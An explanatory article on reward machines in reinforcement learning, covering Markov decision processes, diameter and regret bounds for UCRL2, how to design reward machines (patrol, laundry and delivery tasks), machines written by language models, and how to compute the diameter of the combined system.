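# Reward machines, and how their structure affects how hard a task is to learn

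## Background: decision processes, diameter and regret

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act by trial and error. It acts, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, and it aims to collect as much reward as it can. One way to specify the reward is with a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that rewards the agent according to the order in which events happen. The machine's structure affects how much experience the agent needs before it performs well. The theory behind this predates reward machines and starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions.

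### Markov decision processes

Operations researchers developed the Markov decision process (MDP) in the 1950s. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities and a reward function. At each time step, the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A policy assigns an action to each state. S, A and T are the numbers of states, actions and time steps.

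For example, an agent might move along a corridor of six cells, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right. The states are the cells, and the actions are "left" and "right". Each action moves the agent one cell in that direction, except that the agent stays put if it moves into an end wall. The agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing "right" in cell 6 and 0 for anything else. The best policy is to choose "right" in every cell, which takes the agent to cell 6 and then earns it 1 on every step. An agent that has to learn this policy knows which cells and actions exist, but not where the actions lead or what rewards they give.

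"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A reward is Markovian when it also depends only on the current state and action. This property is useful because, in a finite MDP, some policy that uses only the current state does as well as any policy that uses the whole history.

### Rewards that depend on history

Many tasks do not have this property. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards. In *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2023), Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for delivering an item only if someone requested it earlier. Suppose requests arise in cell 1 of the corridor and the robot hands items over in cell 6. The same action in cell 6 then earns a reward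 of 1 on some visits and 0 on others, and the cell number does not explain the difference.

Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, show how a learner that ignores this can go wrong. Their agent should bring coffee only on request, but it may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort coffee takes to make. Suppose each delivery carries a penalty of 0.3 for effort and earns a reward of 1 if a request is open. If a request is open on half of the visits, a delivery yields 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on average, so the learner always delivers. If a request is open on a fifth of the visits, the average is −0.1, so the learner never delivers. An agent that remembered requests would deliver only when one was open and earn 0.7 each time, which averages 0.35 per visit in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

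The solution is to add the missing memory to the state, which Gaon and Brafman note is possible in all but pathological cases. Here one yes/no variable, "request open", is enough, and the robot can update it from what it observes. The reward is Markovian again when the state is the pair (cell, request open), but the process grows from six states to twelve.

### Three ways to score a learner

Maximizing reward can mean different things depending on how future reward counts, and the literature uses three main criteria. With fixed-length episodes, the agent maximizes its total reward over a known number of steps, after which the environment usually returns to a starting state. With discounting, it maximizes a sum in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With long-run average reward, it maximizes the reward per step as the number of steps grows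 without limit.

The choice can change which behaviour is best. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, construct a process with one real decision, at the start, between three paths. Each path leads after a delay to a steady income:

| Path | Income | Total over 5 steps | Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 per step, after 2 steps | 6 | 16.2 | 2 |
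| Second | 10 per step, after 5 steps | 0 | 59.0 | 10 |
| Third | 11 per step, after 6 steps | 0 | 58.5 | 11 |

Each criterion selects a different path. Discounting favours speed, but only mildly when γ is close to 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that the average criterion cannot distinguish between two policies that differ only in what they earn during an initial period.

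In *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) regard average reward as the natural model for continuing tasks with no reset, such as queueing control or inventory management. Distance between states matters most directly in this setting, because after a failed experiment the agent has to find its own way back.

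### The diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter to measure this kind of distance. Let T(s′ | π, s) be the number of steps that an agent following policy π needs to reach state s′ for the first time from state s. Then

D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of [ min over policies π of E[ T(s′ | π, s) ] ].

For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the least expected time. The diameter is the largest of these times over all pairs. The policy can differ from pair to pair, so no single policy has to be good at reaching every state. The diameter does not depend on rewards.

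In the corridor, the fastest trip from cell i to cell j takes |i − j| steps. The longest such trip runs from one end to the other, so D = 5.

Uncertain moves lengthen the trips. If each move succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent in place, a step to the next cell takes two attempts on average and the diameter doubles to 10. RiverSwim, a standard test problem, is a corridor with a current. Moves to the left always succeed. A move to the right from a middle cell succeeds with probability 0.35, leaves the agent in place with probability 0.6, and carries it one cell back with probability 0.05; from the first cell it succeeds with probability 0.6. If e(i) is the expected time to get from cell i to the next one, then e(1) = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, and for the middle cells e(i) = (1 + 0.05·e(i−1))/0.35, which soon settles near 3.33. The sum over five cells is 14.72, which matches the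 diameter that Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020) report for six states in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*. For 100 states they report 328.06. The trip downstream in the six-state version still takes only 5 steps, but the diameter is the expected time of the slowest trip, which is upstream.

The number of states therefore does not determine the diameter. Jaksch and colleagues proved that D is at least log_A S − 3, so a well-connected process can have many states and still have a small diameter. D has no upper limit. If the agent can enter some cell but never leave it, the expected time from that cell to any other is infinite, and so is D. A process with a finite diameter is called communicating, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other state under some policy.

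### Regret, and why distance makes exploration expensive

The usual measure of a learner's performance in this setting is regret, the reward that an optimal policy would have collected minus the reward that the learner did collect. Write ρ* for the best achievable long-run average reward. In a communicating process ρ* does not depend on the starting state, and the regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = T·ρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

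Regret counts every mistake, including those made while learning. If it grows like √T, where T is the number of steps, then taking a hundred times as many steps multiplies regret by ten and reduces the average loss per step to a tenth.

In the corridor ρ* = 1. An agent that starts in cell 1 and already knows the best policy loses 5 units of reward on the way to cell 6 and nothing afterwards. If an agent that has settled in cell 6 goes back to test "left" in cell 1, it walks five steps there, takes one step for the test and walks five steps back, so it gives up 11 units of reward for one observation. In a problem with a single state, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit, the same test would take one step. In general, according to Jaksch and colleagues, an exploratory action can take the learner into a bad part of the process, from which it may need up to D steps to return.

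An infinite diameter is worse, because a single mistake can make regret grow in proportion to T. Suppose that an unmarked hatch in cell 3 leads to a room with no reward and no exit. A learner that tries the hatch loses 1 on every remaining step, whatever it does later. But a learner that never tries unknown hatches will miss the reward in processes where one of them leads somewhere better. This is why Rosenberg and Mansour say in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* that one must constrain the connectivity of an MDP to get non-trivial regret bounds.

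Regret here compares the learner with the optimal policy following its own path, not the learner's. Some work on discounted rewards instead compares the learner with the best it could do from the states it visits, and Jaksch and colleagues show how lenient that can be. With γ = 0, an agent that never leaves cell 1 has no regret in this second sense, because no action in cell 1 gives an immediate reward.

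### Optimism and the UCRL2 algorithm

An agent needs a rule for deciding when a distant state is worth the steps needed to reach it. One well-studied rule is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if the environment were as favourable as the evidence still allows. The agent does well if this optimistic belief is right, and otherwise it collects data where the belief was wrong and corrects it.

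UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, applies the rule to a whole MDP. It works in internal episodes, which have nothing to do with resets of the environment:

1. For every state-action pair, the algorithm counts the visits so far, N, and computes the average reward and the observed frequencies of the next states.
2. It draws a confidence set around these estimates. At step t, the true transition probabilities should lie within √(14·S·log(2At/δ)/N) of the observed frequencies, where the distance is the sum of absolute differences and δ is the accepted probability of error. A similar interval surrounds the average reward.
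3. Among all MDPs that fit inside the confidence sets, it finds the most favourable one, together with a nearly optimal policy for it. The calculation is ordinary value iteration with one addition: in each round it moves as much probability as the confidence set permits towards the most valuable next state and takes it from the least valuable ones.
4. The agent follows this policy until the visits to some state-action pair during the episode equal all the visits to that pair before it. The count for the pair has then doubled, and a new episode begins.

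The doubling rule limits how often the agent changes its policy. Each change can leave the agent in a bad state for the new policy, which can add up to D to the regret. Jaksch and colleagues show that the number of episodes is at most SA·log₂(8T/(SA)). For the corridor, this allows at most about 232 policies in a million steps.

The confidence sets are very wide. In the corridor at step 1,000, with δ = 0.05, a pair needs more than 237 visits before its transition set excludes anything, because two distributions differ by at most 2 on this measure. The 12 pairs average only 83 visits each by then. This fits the remark by Bourel, Maillard and Talebi that UCRL2 and its variants go through long burn-in phases in simple environments before learning takes place.

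### The 2010 bounds

Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 in any communicating MDP satisfies

Regret(T) ≤ 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ))

for every T > 1, with rewards between 0 and 1. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, the bound is of order D·S·√(AT).

The values of any two states differ by at most the diameter D, because an agent starting in state s′ can walk to s″ in at most D steps on average and then behave as if it had started there, missing at most D units of reward on the way. An error in the transition probabilities can therefore distort the predicted value by at most roughly D times the size of the error, which is of order √(S/N). Summing 1/√N over T steps spread across SA pairs gives a total of order √(SAT), and multiplying this by D·√S gives D·S·√(AT).

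A companion lower bound applies to every algorithm. For S and A of at least 10, D ≥ 20·log_A S and T ≥ DSA, there is an MDP of that size and diameter on which the expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). The proof builds this MDP from many copies of a two-state process, with reward 0 in one state and 1 in the other. Every action switches between the two states with the same small probability, p = 4/D, except for one action in one copy, which leaves the zero-reward state slightly more often. If D = 100, then p = 0.04, and raising the probability of leaving the zero-reward state to 0.042 increases the long-run average reward from 0.5 to only about 0.512. The learner has to find this action among roughly SA/4 candidates, and because switches are rare when D is large, each step of testing reveals little.

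The two bounds differ by a factor of order √(DS). Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right dependence on S and D, and Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) note in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that later algorithms have matched it up to logarithms. Shihab and colleagues point out that the constants 34 and 0.015 are not directly comparable, since 34 comes from a high-probability bound with a logarithm in it and 0.015 from a bound on an expected value without one. The upper bound also does not predict what will happen in a small problem. For the corridor with δ = 0.05, it exceeds T, the most that any learner can lose, until about 43 million steps have passed.

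The bounds are more useful for comparing tasks. If the diameter triples while S and A stay the same, as roughly happens between the plain corridor and RiverSwim, the upper bound triples and the lower bound grows by a factor of about 1.7. But the lower bound applies to the worst process with a given diameter, and a particular process may be much easier. Zamir and colleagues prove nearly constant regret for deterministic processes, for example. Adding memory to the corridor, in the form of the "request open" variable, doubles S and therefore the upper bound, even if D stays at 5. D may well rise too, because a robot that has just made a delivery in cell 6 must go back to cell 1 before it can stand in cell 6 with a request open again.

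## Writing a task as a reward machine

The "request open" variable from the delivery task is a small reward machine with two states, "no request" and "request open". A request moves the machine from the first state to the second, and a delivery moves it back and earns a reward of 1. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), introduced reward machines as a general way to write such rewards. They pointed out that agents usually receive the reward function as a black box, but that an agent that could see the function's structure might break the task into parts and learn faster.

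### Definition

Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, define a reward machine as a tuple (𝒬, 2^AP, τ, ν):

- 𝒬 is a finite set of machine states. Q is their number.
- AP is a list of events. Each input to the machine is a label σ, the set of events that are true at one time step, and 2^AP is the set of all possible labels.
- τ is the transition function, which gives the next machine state τ(q, σ).
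- ν is the output function, which gives the reward ν(q, σ).

A labelling function L links the machine to the environment. When the agent takes action a in environment state o, the label is σ = L(o, a). From its current state q, the machine outputs the reward ν(q, σ) and moves to τ(q, σ), while the environment moves to its own next state. An empty label leaves the machine state unchanged. The agent observes both the environment state and the machine state and uses them to choose its next action.

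*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) calls a machine of this kind "simple" because each transition outputs a number. In the general version, each transition outputs a reward function, which can also depend on details that the events don't capture. The HalfCheetah task requires the general version. In it, a simulated running robot earns 1,000 for each lap between two points, minus a small penalty at every step for the force it applies to its joints.

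### The patrol task

Suppose that a robot moves on a grid with corners A, B, C and D, and should earn 1 each time it has visited all four in that order. A designer can write the machine in five steps:

1. Choose the events. The reward depends only on visits to the corners, so AP = {A, B, C, D}. With too few events, the designer cannot write the task at all. As Krug and Neider note in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), even a plain reward for reaching one particular state needs an event for that state.
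2. Define the labelling function. L(o, a) = {A} if o is corner A, whatever the action, and likewise for the other corners. In all other cells the label is empty. Four events allow 2⁴ = 16 labels, but only five occur, because the robot cannot be in two corners at once.
3. List what the agent must remember. Here it is only which corner comes next, so there are four machine states, q_A to q_D. Two histories can share a machine state if every possible continuation earns the same rewards after both. "A" and "A, then C" share the state q_B, because in both cases the robot still needs B, C and D.
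4. Draw the transitions. The right corner moves the machine forward. The designer also has to decide what a wrong corner does, and here it does nothing.
5. Attach the rewards. Only D in state q_D earns 1.

Each entry of the resulting table gives the next machine state and the reward:

| Machine state | ∅ | {A} | {B} | {C} | {D} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q_A (A is next) | q_A, 0 | q_B, 0 | q_A, 0 | q_A, 0 | q_A, 0 |
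| q_B (B is next) | q_B, 0 | q_B, 0 | q_C, 0 | q_B, 0 | q_B, 0 |
| q_C (C is next) | q_C, 0 | q_C, 0 | q_C, 0 | q_D, 0 | q_C, 0 |
| q_D (D is next) | q_D, 0 | q_D, 0 | q_D, 0 | q_D, 0 | q_A, 1 |

If the machine starts in q_A and the robot visits A, C, B, C and D in that order, the machine moves to q_B, stays there at the first C, and then moves to q_C, q_D and back to q_A. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

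Reaching a wrong corner could also end the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues use tasks like this in a world of moving coloured balls, where the agent fails if it touches any ball other than the next one in the sequence.

A table makes it easy to check that each pair of state and label has exactly one entry. Diagrams usually put logical formulas on the arrows instead, so two arrows out of the same state can apply at once. For example, in an office task from Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2*, the agent has to fetch coffee and mail without stepping on decorations. One arrow out of the initial state requires "coffee and no decoration" and another requires "mail and no decoration". Both would apply if the coffee and the mail were in the same place, but in this task they are in different places.

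The third step determines Q, which can grow quickly when the agent can do the parts of a task in any order. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a grid with six objects, two in each of three colours. If the agent must visit all six in any order, it has to remember which of the 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of objects it has already visited. One of the paper's tasks requires red objects before blue ones and blue before green, which leaves 10 of the 64.

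### Acting in a state or arriving in one

With L(o, a), an event happens when the agent acts in a state, so the robot counts as having visited corner A once it takes an action there. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues instead labelled the state the agent reaches. Their 2020 version labels the whole transition (o, a, o′), which can express both conventions.

Labels on arrival bring each reward forward by one step, which does not change the long-run average but matters at the beginning and end of a task. If the environment ends the episode as soon as the agent enters the goal cell, the agent never acts there, so a label that depends on acting there never occurs. If the patrol robot starts in corner A, its first action counts as a visit under L(o, a), but under arrival labels the starting position does not count. L(o, a) also cannot indicate whether an uncertain move succeeded, because it does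 not depend on o′.

### Tasks that end and tasks that continue

Toro Icarte and colleagues allow a reward machine to have terminal states, which end the episode. In their coffee task, the episode ends with a reward of 1 when the agent delivers coffee to the office, and with a reward of 0 when it steps on a decoration. Machines for endless tasks have no terminal states.

Bourel and colleagues use only machines without terminal states, which suits the long-run average reward they study. If the patrol machine stopped for good after one lap, every policy would have a long-run average reward of 0. The diameter would also be infinite, because the agent could never leave the final machine state. The transition from q_D back to q_A avoids both problems.

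### Random transitions: the laundry task

The patrol machine is deterministic. In a probabilistic reward machine, τ(q′ | q, σ) is the probability of moving from q to q′ on label σ. Bourel and colleagues use this extension because opening a door may take several turns of a key or several swipes of a card.

In the laundry task, an agent carries a basket of dirty clothes from the upper hall of a building to a washer in the lower hall. The washer needs an access card, which the agent can collect before or after the basket. The agent receives a reward once it has done the laundry and returned the card and the basket to their places, and a penalty if it runs the washer without clothes. The reward machine's states record what the agent is carrying (nothing, the basket, the card or both) and what has happened at the washer.

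An attempt to start the washer succeeds with probability 0.95 if the agent has the card and 0.01 if it does not, so the agent needs on average about 1.05 attempts with the card and 100 without it. The event is the same in both cases, and the machine state determines which probability applies.

The randomness is in the reward machine because the environment state is only the agent's location. Separately, the agent's moves are also random. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and to each side with probability 0.15. If the environment state also recorded the card and whether the washer was running, the labelling function could output "washer running" as an event, and a deterministic machine would be enough.

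### What a reward machine can express

A reward machine can express any reward that depends on history only through regular languages, which are sets of sequences that a finite automaton can recognize. Such rewards can describe sub-tasks in a fixed order or in any order, loops such as the patrol, conditions, and prohibitions such as never stepping on a decoration. If the reward is already Markovian, the general kind of machine needs only one state.

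Reward machines cannot count without limit. Suppose requests can pile up and the delivery robot should earn a reward of 1 for each one it serves. Keeping track of up to three open requests takes four machine states, but if the queue can grow without limit, no finite number of states is enough. Counting to a fixed limit is possible but can take many states. A patrol machine that rewards only every tenth lap needs 40.

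Alechina and Logan list more expressive extensions. Pushdown reward machines add a stack, and counting reward automata add counters. A counting reward automaton with two counters can encode any problem that a Turing machine can represent. But the memory can then take infinitely many values, so regret bounds that grow with the number of states, like the one for UCRL2, no longer apply.

### Translation from temporal logic

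Instead of drawing a machine, a designer can state the task in a formal language and let software build it. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, proposed reward machines as a common target for several such languages. One of them is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as F ("eventually") and G ("always") to ordinary logic. Its variant for finite histories, LTLf, suits tasks that end. One lap of the patrol is

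F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ F D))),

which means that A eventually happens, then B, then C, then D. Adding "∧ G ¬d" would forbid event d, say a step on a decoration, throughout.

Alechina and Logan describe how to translate the formula into a reward machine. A tool such as LTLf2DFA first turns the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, in which several transitions may apply at once, and then into a deterministic one. The designer adds a reward of 1 for reaching an accepting state, a large penalty for reaching a state from which success is impossible, and 0 elsewhere. An optimal policy for the resulting machine satisfies the formula whenever that is possible. Alechina and Logan suggest a penalty of −∞, but the regret bounds for UCRL2 assume rewards between 0 and 1, and −∞ cannot be rescaled to fit that range.

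This gives five states for the patrol formula, one for each corner still to come and one for success. Merging the success state with the start state turns the single lap into the endless patrol.

A short formula can produce a large machine, because in the worst case the number of machine states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, the function 2^(2^n) is 16 for n = 2, 256 for n = 3 and 65,536 for n = 4. The patrol formula does not cause this problem.

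Software can also build a reward machine from a plan. A single plan fixes the order of the sub-tasks, even where the task does not require one. Alechina and Logan point to work that builds the machine from all the partially ordered plans for a task, which leaves the agent free to choose the shortest route. Toro Icarte and colleagues made a similar change by hand in a Minecraft-like world, where their machine for building a bridge lets the agent get iron and wood in either order.

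### Machines written by language models

Language models can write reward machines from plain-language descriptions of a task. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote both the machine and Python code for the labelling function. A second model checked each draft for unnecessary states, missing events, unintended loops and rewards that an agent could exploit, and GPT-4o then revised it.

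People still had to correct some machines. In a task with a locked door, the machine did not account for the agent dropping the key. In a corridor task, the rewards were too sparse. In robot-arm tasks, the reward values led the agent to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, until a person rescaled them. Nobody corrected the machines for a further 1,000 tasks, but only another language model judged whether those machines were correct.

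In a stricter test, Parac and Ardon compared generated machines with expert-written ones on 12 tasks, with ten runs per task. In 114 of the 120 runs, the generated machine was equivalent to the expert's, meaning the two behaved identically on every sequence of labels. The other six were malformed. When the experts supplied the events, all 120 were equivalent. Writing the machine is close to a solved problem for short tasks like these, with at most six objects.

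The labelling function is harder to define when the agent sees only images. Parac and Ardon use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to label which events are true in each image. In one task, the agent patrols three coloured triangles. With these labels and an expert-written reward machine, it completed as many laps as an agent with perfect labels. When the vision-language model was instead used to judge success on the whole task, with no reward machine, the agent completed only 9% as many.

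Other methods infer the machine from the agent's own experience.

### Symbolic reward machines

Krug and Neider remove the separate labelling function. In their symbolic reward machines, each transition has a guard, which is a formula about the environment state itself. If corner A of the patrol grid is the cell with coordinates (0, 0), the guard for A is "x = 0 and y = 0". With continuous coordinates, it might be "0 ≤ x < 1 and 0 ≤ y < 1". In each machine state, at least one guard must always be true, and guards that lead to different machine states must never be true together.

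The main benefit of a symbolic machine is that it works with unmodified standard software environments, which output a state and a reward but no events. It does not make learning faster. Krug and Neider trained the same kind of learner with ordinary and symbolic machines, and with equal random seeds the results were identical, as they had expected. Learners with either machine did much better than a deep network that received the last 100 environment states instead of a machine state, even though 100 states should have been enough to cover the tasks.

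Unless an algorithm learns the guards, someone must still know where corner A is and write its location into the guard instead of the labelling function. Guards are also practical only when the environment state consists of meaningful numbers. A formula that recognizes a red triangle from camera pixels would be very hard to write.

### Common errors

Some errors are slips that a careful reader can catch. The Minecraft-like machine printed in *ARM-FM* moves from wood to stone to iron to diamond, but lists all four rewards as if they belonged to the first transition. As written, it would reward the agent only for collecting wood. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the experiment presumably used a correct version. In another printed example, the code for the event "entered goal room" only tests whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid.

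Another error is to forget that an event can stay true. Suppose a designer simplifies the patrol to one machine state that gives 0.25 for any corner. A robot that keeps pushing against the wall in corner A then earns 0.25 at every step. On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot that patrols properly earns 1 per lap of 16 steps, or about 0.06 per step.

The most serious kind of error is a loop that rewards the agent even if it never completes the task. Such loops often arise from bonuses meant to encourage the agent. Suppose the corridor robot picks up items in cell 1 and receives a reward of 1 for each item it hands over in cell 6. The designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for picking up an item. Putting the item down returns the machine to its initial state with a reward of 0. Picking up, putting down and handing over each take one step.

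| Behaviour | Steps per round | Reward per round | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, deliver, walk back | 12 | 1.3 | 0.108 |
| Pick up, put down | 2 | 0.3 | 0.150 |

The best policy for this machine never delivers anything, and a better learning algorithm will only find that policy sooner. If putting the item down carries a penalty of 0.3, the rewards in the loop add up to zero and delivery is the best policy again. A bonus below 0.2 would also make delivery the best policy, since the loop would then earn less per step than delivery does.

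Creus Castanver and colleagues state a general condition for tasks that end. The rewards around any loop must add up to zero or less, and the final reward must exceed everything the agent can collect without finishing. Their machine for a task with a key and a door meets the loop condition, with 0.2 for picking up the key and −0.2 for losing it. They write that all their machines meet it, but the one printed for robot-arm tasks does not. It gives 0.2 for approaching the object, 0.4 for grasping it and −0.4 for letting go, which returns the machine to its initial state. Each round therefore earns 0.2, and twelve rounds earn 2.4, more than the 2.3 for carrying the object to its destination and finishing. In most tasks, agents trained with this machine still succeeded more often than agents with only a sparse reward, so the loop did not prevent learning, but the condition's guarantee does not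 apply to this machine.

The condition does not apply to endless tasks, where the agent should earn reward by going round a loop. For example, the rewards in one patrol lap add up to 1. In such tasks the designer has to compare rewards per step, as in the table above, and these depend on both the machine and how long each trip through the environment takes.

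## Building the combined system and computing its diameter

The regret bounds apply to ordinary Markov decision processes (MDPs), so using them requires first combining the environment and the reward machine into a single MDP, called the cross-product MDP. Each of its states is a pair (q, o), where q is a machine state and o is an environment state.

A patrol of the six-cell corridor will serve as the example. The agent should visit the right end, then the left end, and so on forever. The event "right end" occurs when the agent acts in cell 6, and "left end" when it acts in cell 1. The machine has two states and gives a reward of 1 for each completed round:

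| Machine state | ∅ | {right end} | {left end} |
|---|---|---|---|
| q_R (right end is next) | q_R, 0 | q_L, 0 | q_R, 0 |
| q_L (left end is next) | q_L, 0 | q_L, 0 | q_R, 1 |

### The cross-product MDP

To build the combined system, the designer goes through every pair (q, o) and every action a:

1. Find the label σ = L(o, a).
2. Look up the reward ν(q, σ) and the probability τ(q′ | q, σ) of each next machine state.
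3. Look up the probability p(o′ | o, a) of each next environment state.
4. Multiply the two probabilities for each possible next pair.

The result is

P×((q′, o′) | (q, o), a) = p(o′ | o, a) · τ(q′ | q, L(o, a)), with reward ν(q, L(o, a)).

In a deterministic machine, τ is 1 for one next machine state and 0 for the others. For example, choosing "left" in (q_R, 6) produces the label {right end}. The machine moves to q_L and the agent moves to cell 5, so the next pair is (q_L, 5) with probability 1. In a random machine, both factors can lie strictly between 0 and 1. In the laundry task, an agent that acts at the washer with the card in hand starts the washer with probability 0.95 and moves in its intended direction with probability 0.7, so it does both with probability 0.665.

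As with the "request open" variable, the added memory makes the reward Markovian. Acting in (q_L, 1) always earns 1, and acting in (q_R, 1) always earns 0. The next pair also depends only on the current pair and action. To prove this, Bourel and colleagues split the probability of the next pair, given the whole history, into the probability of the next environment state and the probability of the next machine state given that environment state. The first depends only on o and a because the environment is Markovian. The second depends only on q and the label, by the definition of a reward machine.

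A policy for the combined system can choose "right" in (q_R, 3) and "left" in (q_L, 3). A policy that assigns one fixed action to each cell cannot patrol the corridor.

Pairing each of the Q machine states with each of the O environment states gives Q × O pairs, which is 12 for the corridor and 100 for the four-corner patrol on a 5 × 5 grid. The table of transition probabilities grows faster, from O²A = 72 entries for the corridor alone to (QO)²A = 288. But the 288 entries can all be computed from the original 72 and the machine's small table, and some learning algorithms exploit this.

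A learner does not need to write out the big table. In the training loop that Alechina and Logan describe, the program stores the environment state and the machine state, updates both after every action, and gives the pair to an ordinary learning algorithm. Computing the diameter, however, requires the transition probabilities or good estimates of them.

### Computing the diameter

The cross-product diameter D× is the diameter of the combined system. The designer can compute it one target at a time:

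1. Choose a target pair g and make it absorbing, so that every action in g leads back to g.
2. Find h(s), the smallest expected number of steps from each pair s to g. These values satisfy h(g) = 0 and, for every other pair, h(s) = 1 + min over actions a of Σ P×(s′ | s, a)·h(s′).
3. Record the largest h(s).
4. Repeat for all Q × O targets and take the largest recorded value.

For the second step, one can start with h = 0 everywhere and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Bourel and colleagues use an equivalent method that gives a reward of 1 per step at the target and 0 everywhere else. An agent that starts in s misses one unit of reward for each step it takes to reach the target, so the difference in value between starting at the target and starting in s equals the travel time.

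With (q_L, 1) as the target, the corridor patrol gives these travel times:

| Start | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q_R | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| q_L | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In q_L the agent only has to walk left, but in q_R it first has to walk to cell 6 and act there. The longest trip, from (q_R, 1) to (q_L, 1), takes 10 steps. Five steps to the right take the agent to (q_R, 6), one step to the left switches the machine and takes the agent to (q_L, 5), and four more steps to the left take it to (q_L, 1). The agent ends in the cell where it started, and only the machine state has changed.

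For the targets (q_L, 2) to (q_L, 6), the longest trips take 9, 8, 7, 6 and 6 steps. The longest trips to the targets in q_R are the mirror image of those in q_L, with another 10-step trip from (q_L, 6) to (q_R, 6). So D× = 10, twice the corridor's diameter of 5. Getting from (q_R, 6) to (q_R, 5) takes 9 steps even though the cells are adjacent, because any action in (q_R, 6) switches the machine to q_L and the agent has to visit the left end to switch it back.

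A two-state reward machine can increase the diameter by less than a factor of two. In the six-cell RiverSwim, the trip upstream takes 14.72 steps on average and the trip downstream takes 5. The worst trip in the combined system includes one of each, so the diameter is 19.72, compared with 14.72 for RiverSwim alone. Bourel and colleagues combined RiverSwim with a two-state patrol machine of this kind, and the values they report for their regret bounds imply a diameter of about 19.7.

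### Events that occur on arrival

Now suppose that "right end" occurs when the agent arrives in cell 6, and "left end" when it arrives in cell 1. The agent can no longer enter (q_R, 6), because the machine switches to q_L on arrival. It cannot enter (q_L, 1) either. If either pair is the target, h rises by 1 in every round of the calculation, so the formal diameter is infinite.

The task is no harder than before. The best policy still completes a round every 10 steps and earns 0.1 per step. The designer can delete the two unreachable pairs, which leaves ten pairs with a diameter of 9. One of the longest trips runs from (q_R, 1) to (q_L, 2), with five steps to cell 6 and four steps back to cell 2.

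Deleting the unreachable pairs also helps learning, because an optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2 can waste time looking for a way into them. An algorithm that knows the reward machine can rule them out from the start.

### Checking that the system is communicating

A designer can find out whether the diameter is finite without computing it. Only the possible transitions matter for this, not their exact probabilities. Draw an arrow from one pair to another if some action can lead there. The system is communicating if one can follow arrows from every pair to every other pair, and two searches are enough to check this:

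1. Search forward from the starting pair. The agent can never visit any pair that this search misses, so the designer can delete it.
2. Among the remaining pairs, search backward from the starting pair, against the arrows. If this search misses a pair, the agent can get there but cannot get back.

A pair that the backward search misses usually belongs to a trap. The exception is when the agent can never return to its starting pair but leaving it does no harm. For example, with events on arrival, an agent that begins in cell 6 with the machine in q_R can never return to that pair, but it can still patrol as usual. In that case, the designer should repeat the search from a later pair.

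Bourel and colleagues note that the environment and the machine can both be communicating while the combined system is not, so checking them separately is not enough. For example, suppose a third event, "middle", occurs when the agent acts in cells 2 to 5, and a designer wants to reward the agent for acting at the right end directly after the left end. The machine has three states. "Left end" moves it from q₀ to q₁. From q₁, "right end" moves it to q₂ with a reward of 1, while "middle" moves it back to q₀. From q₂, "left end" moves it to q₀.

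Considered alone, the machine has a path from every state to every other, and the corridor is connected too. But the agent cannot walk from cell 1 to cell 6 without acting in a middle cell, so the machine never enters q₂. Deleting all the unreachable pairs makes the diameter finite but also removes the only reward in the task, so it helps to look at the pairs a search has missed before deleting them.

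The combined system can also be communicating but have a very large diameter. In a two-state environment from Bourel and colleagues, the reward machine requires several rare events in a row. As these events become rarer, the environment's diameter approaches 1, while the combined system's diameter grows without limit.

### Failure states, one-off tasks and resets

Some reward machines are designed with states they can never leave. In the office task, the machine stays in a failure state once the agent steps on a decoration and in a success state once it makes a delivery, so D× is infinite.

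The usual remedy is to end the episode when the agent reaches such a state. In Alechina and Logan's loop, the next episode starts with both the environment and the machine in their initial states, so a mistake makes the agent lose at most the rest of one episode.

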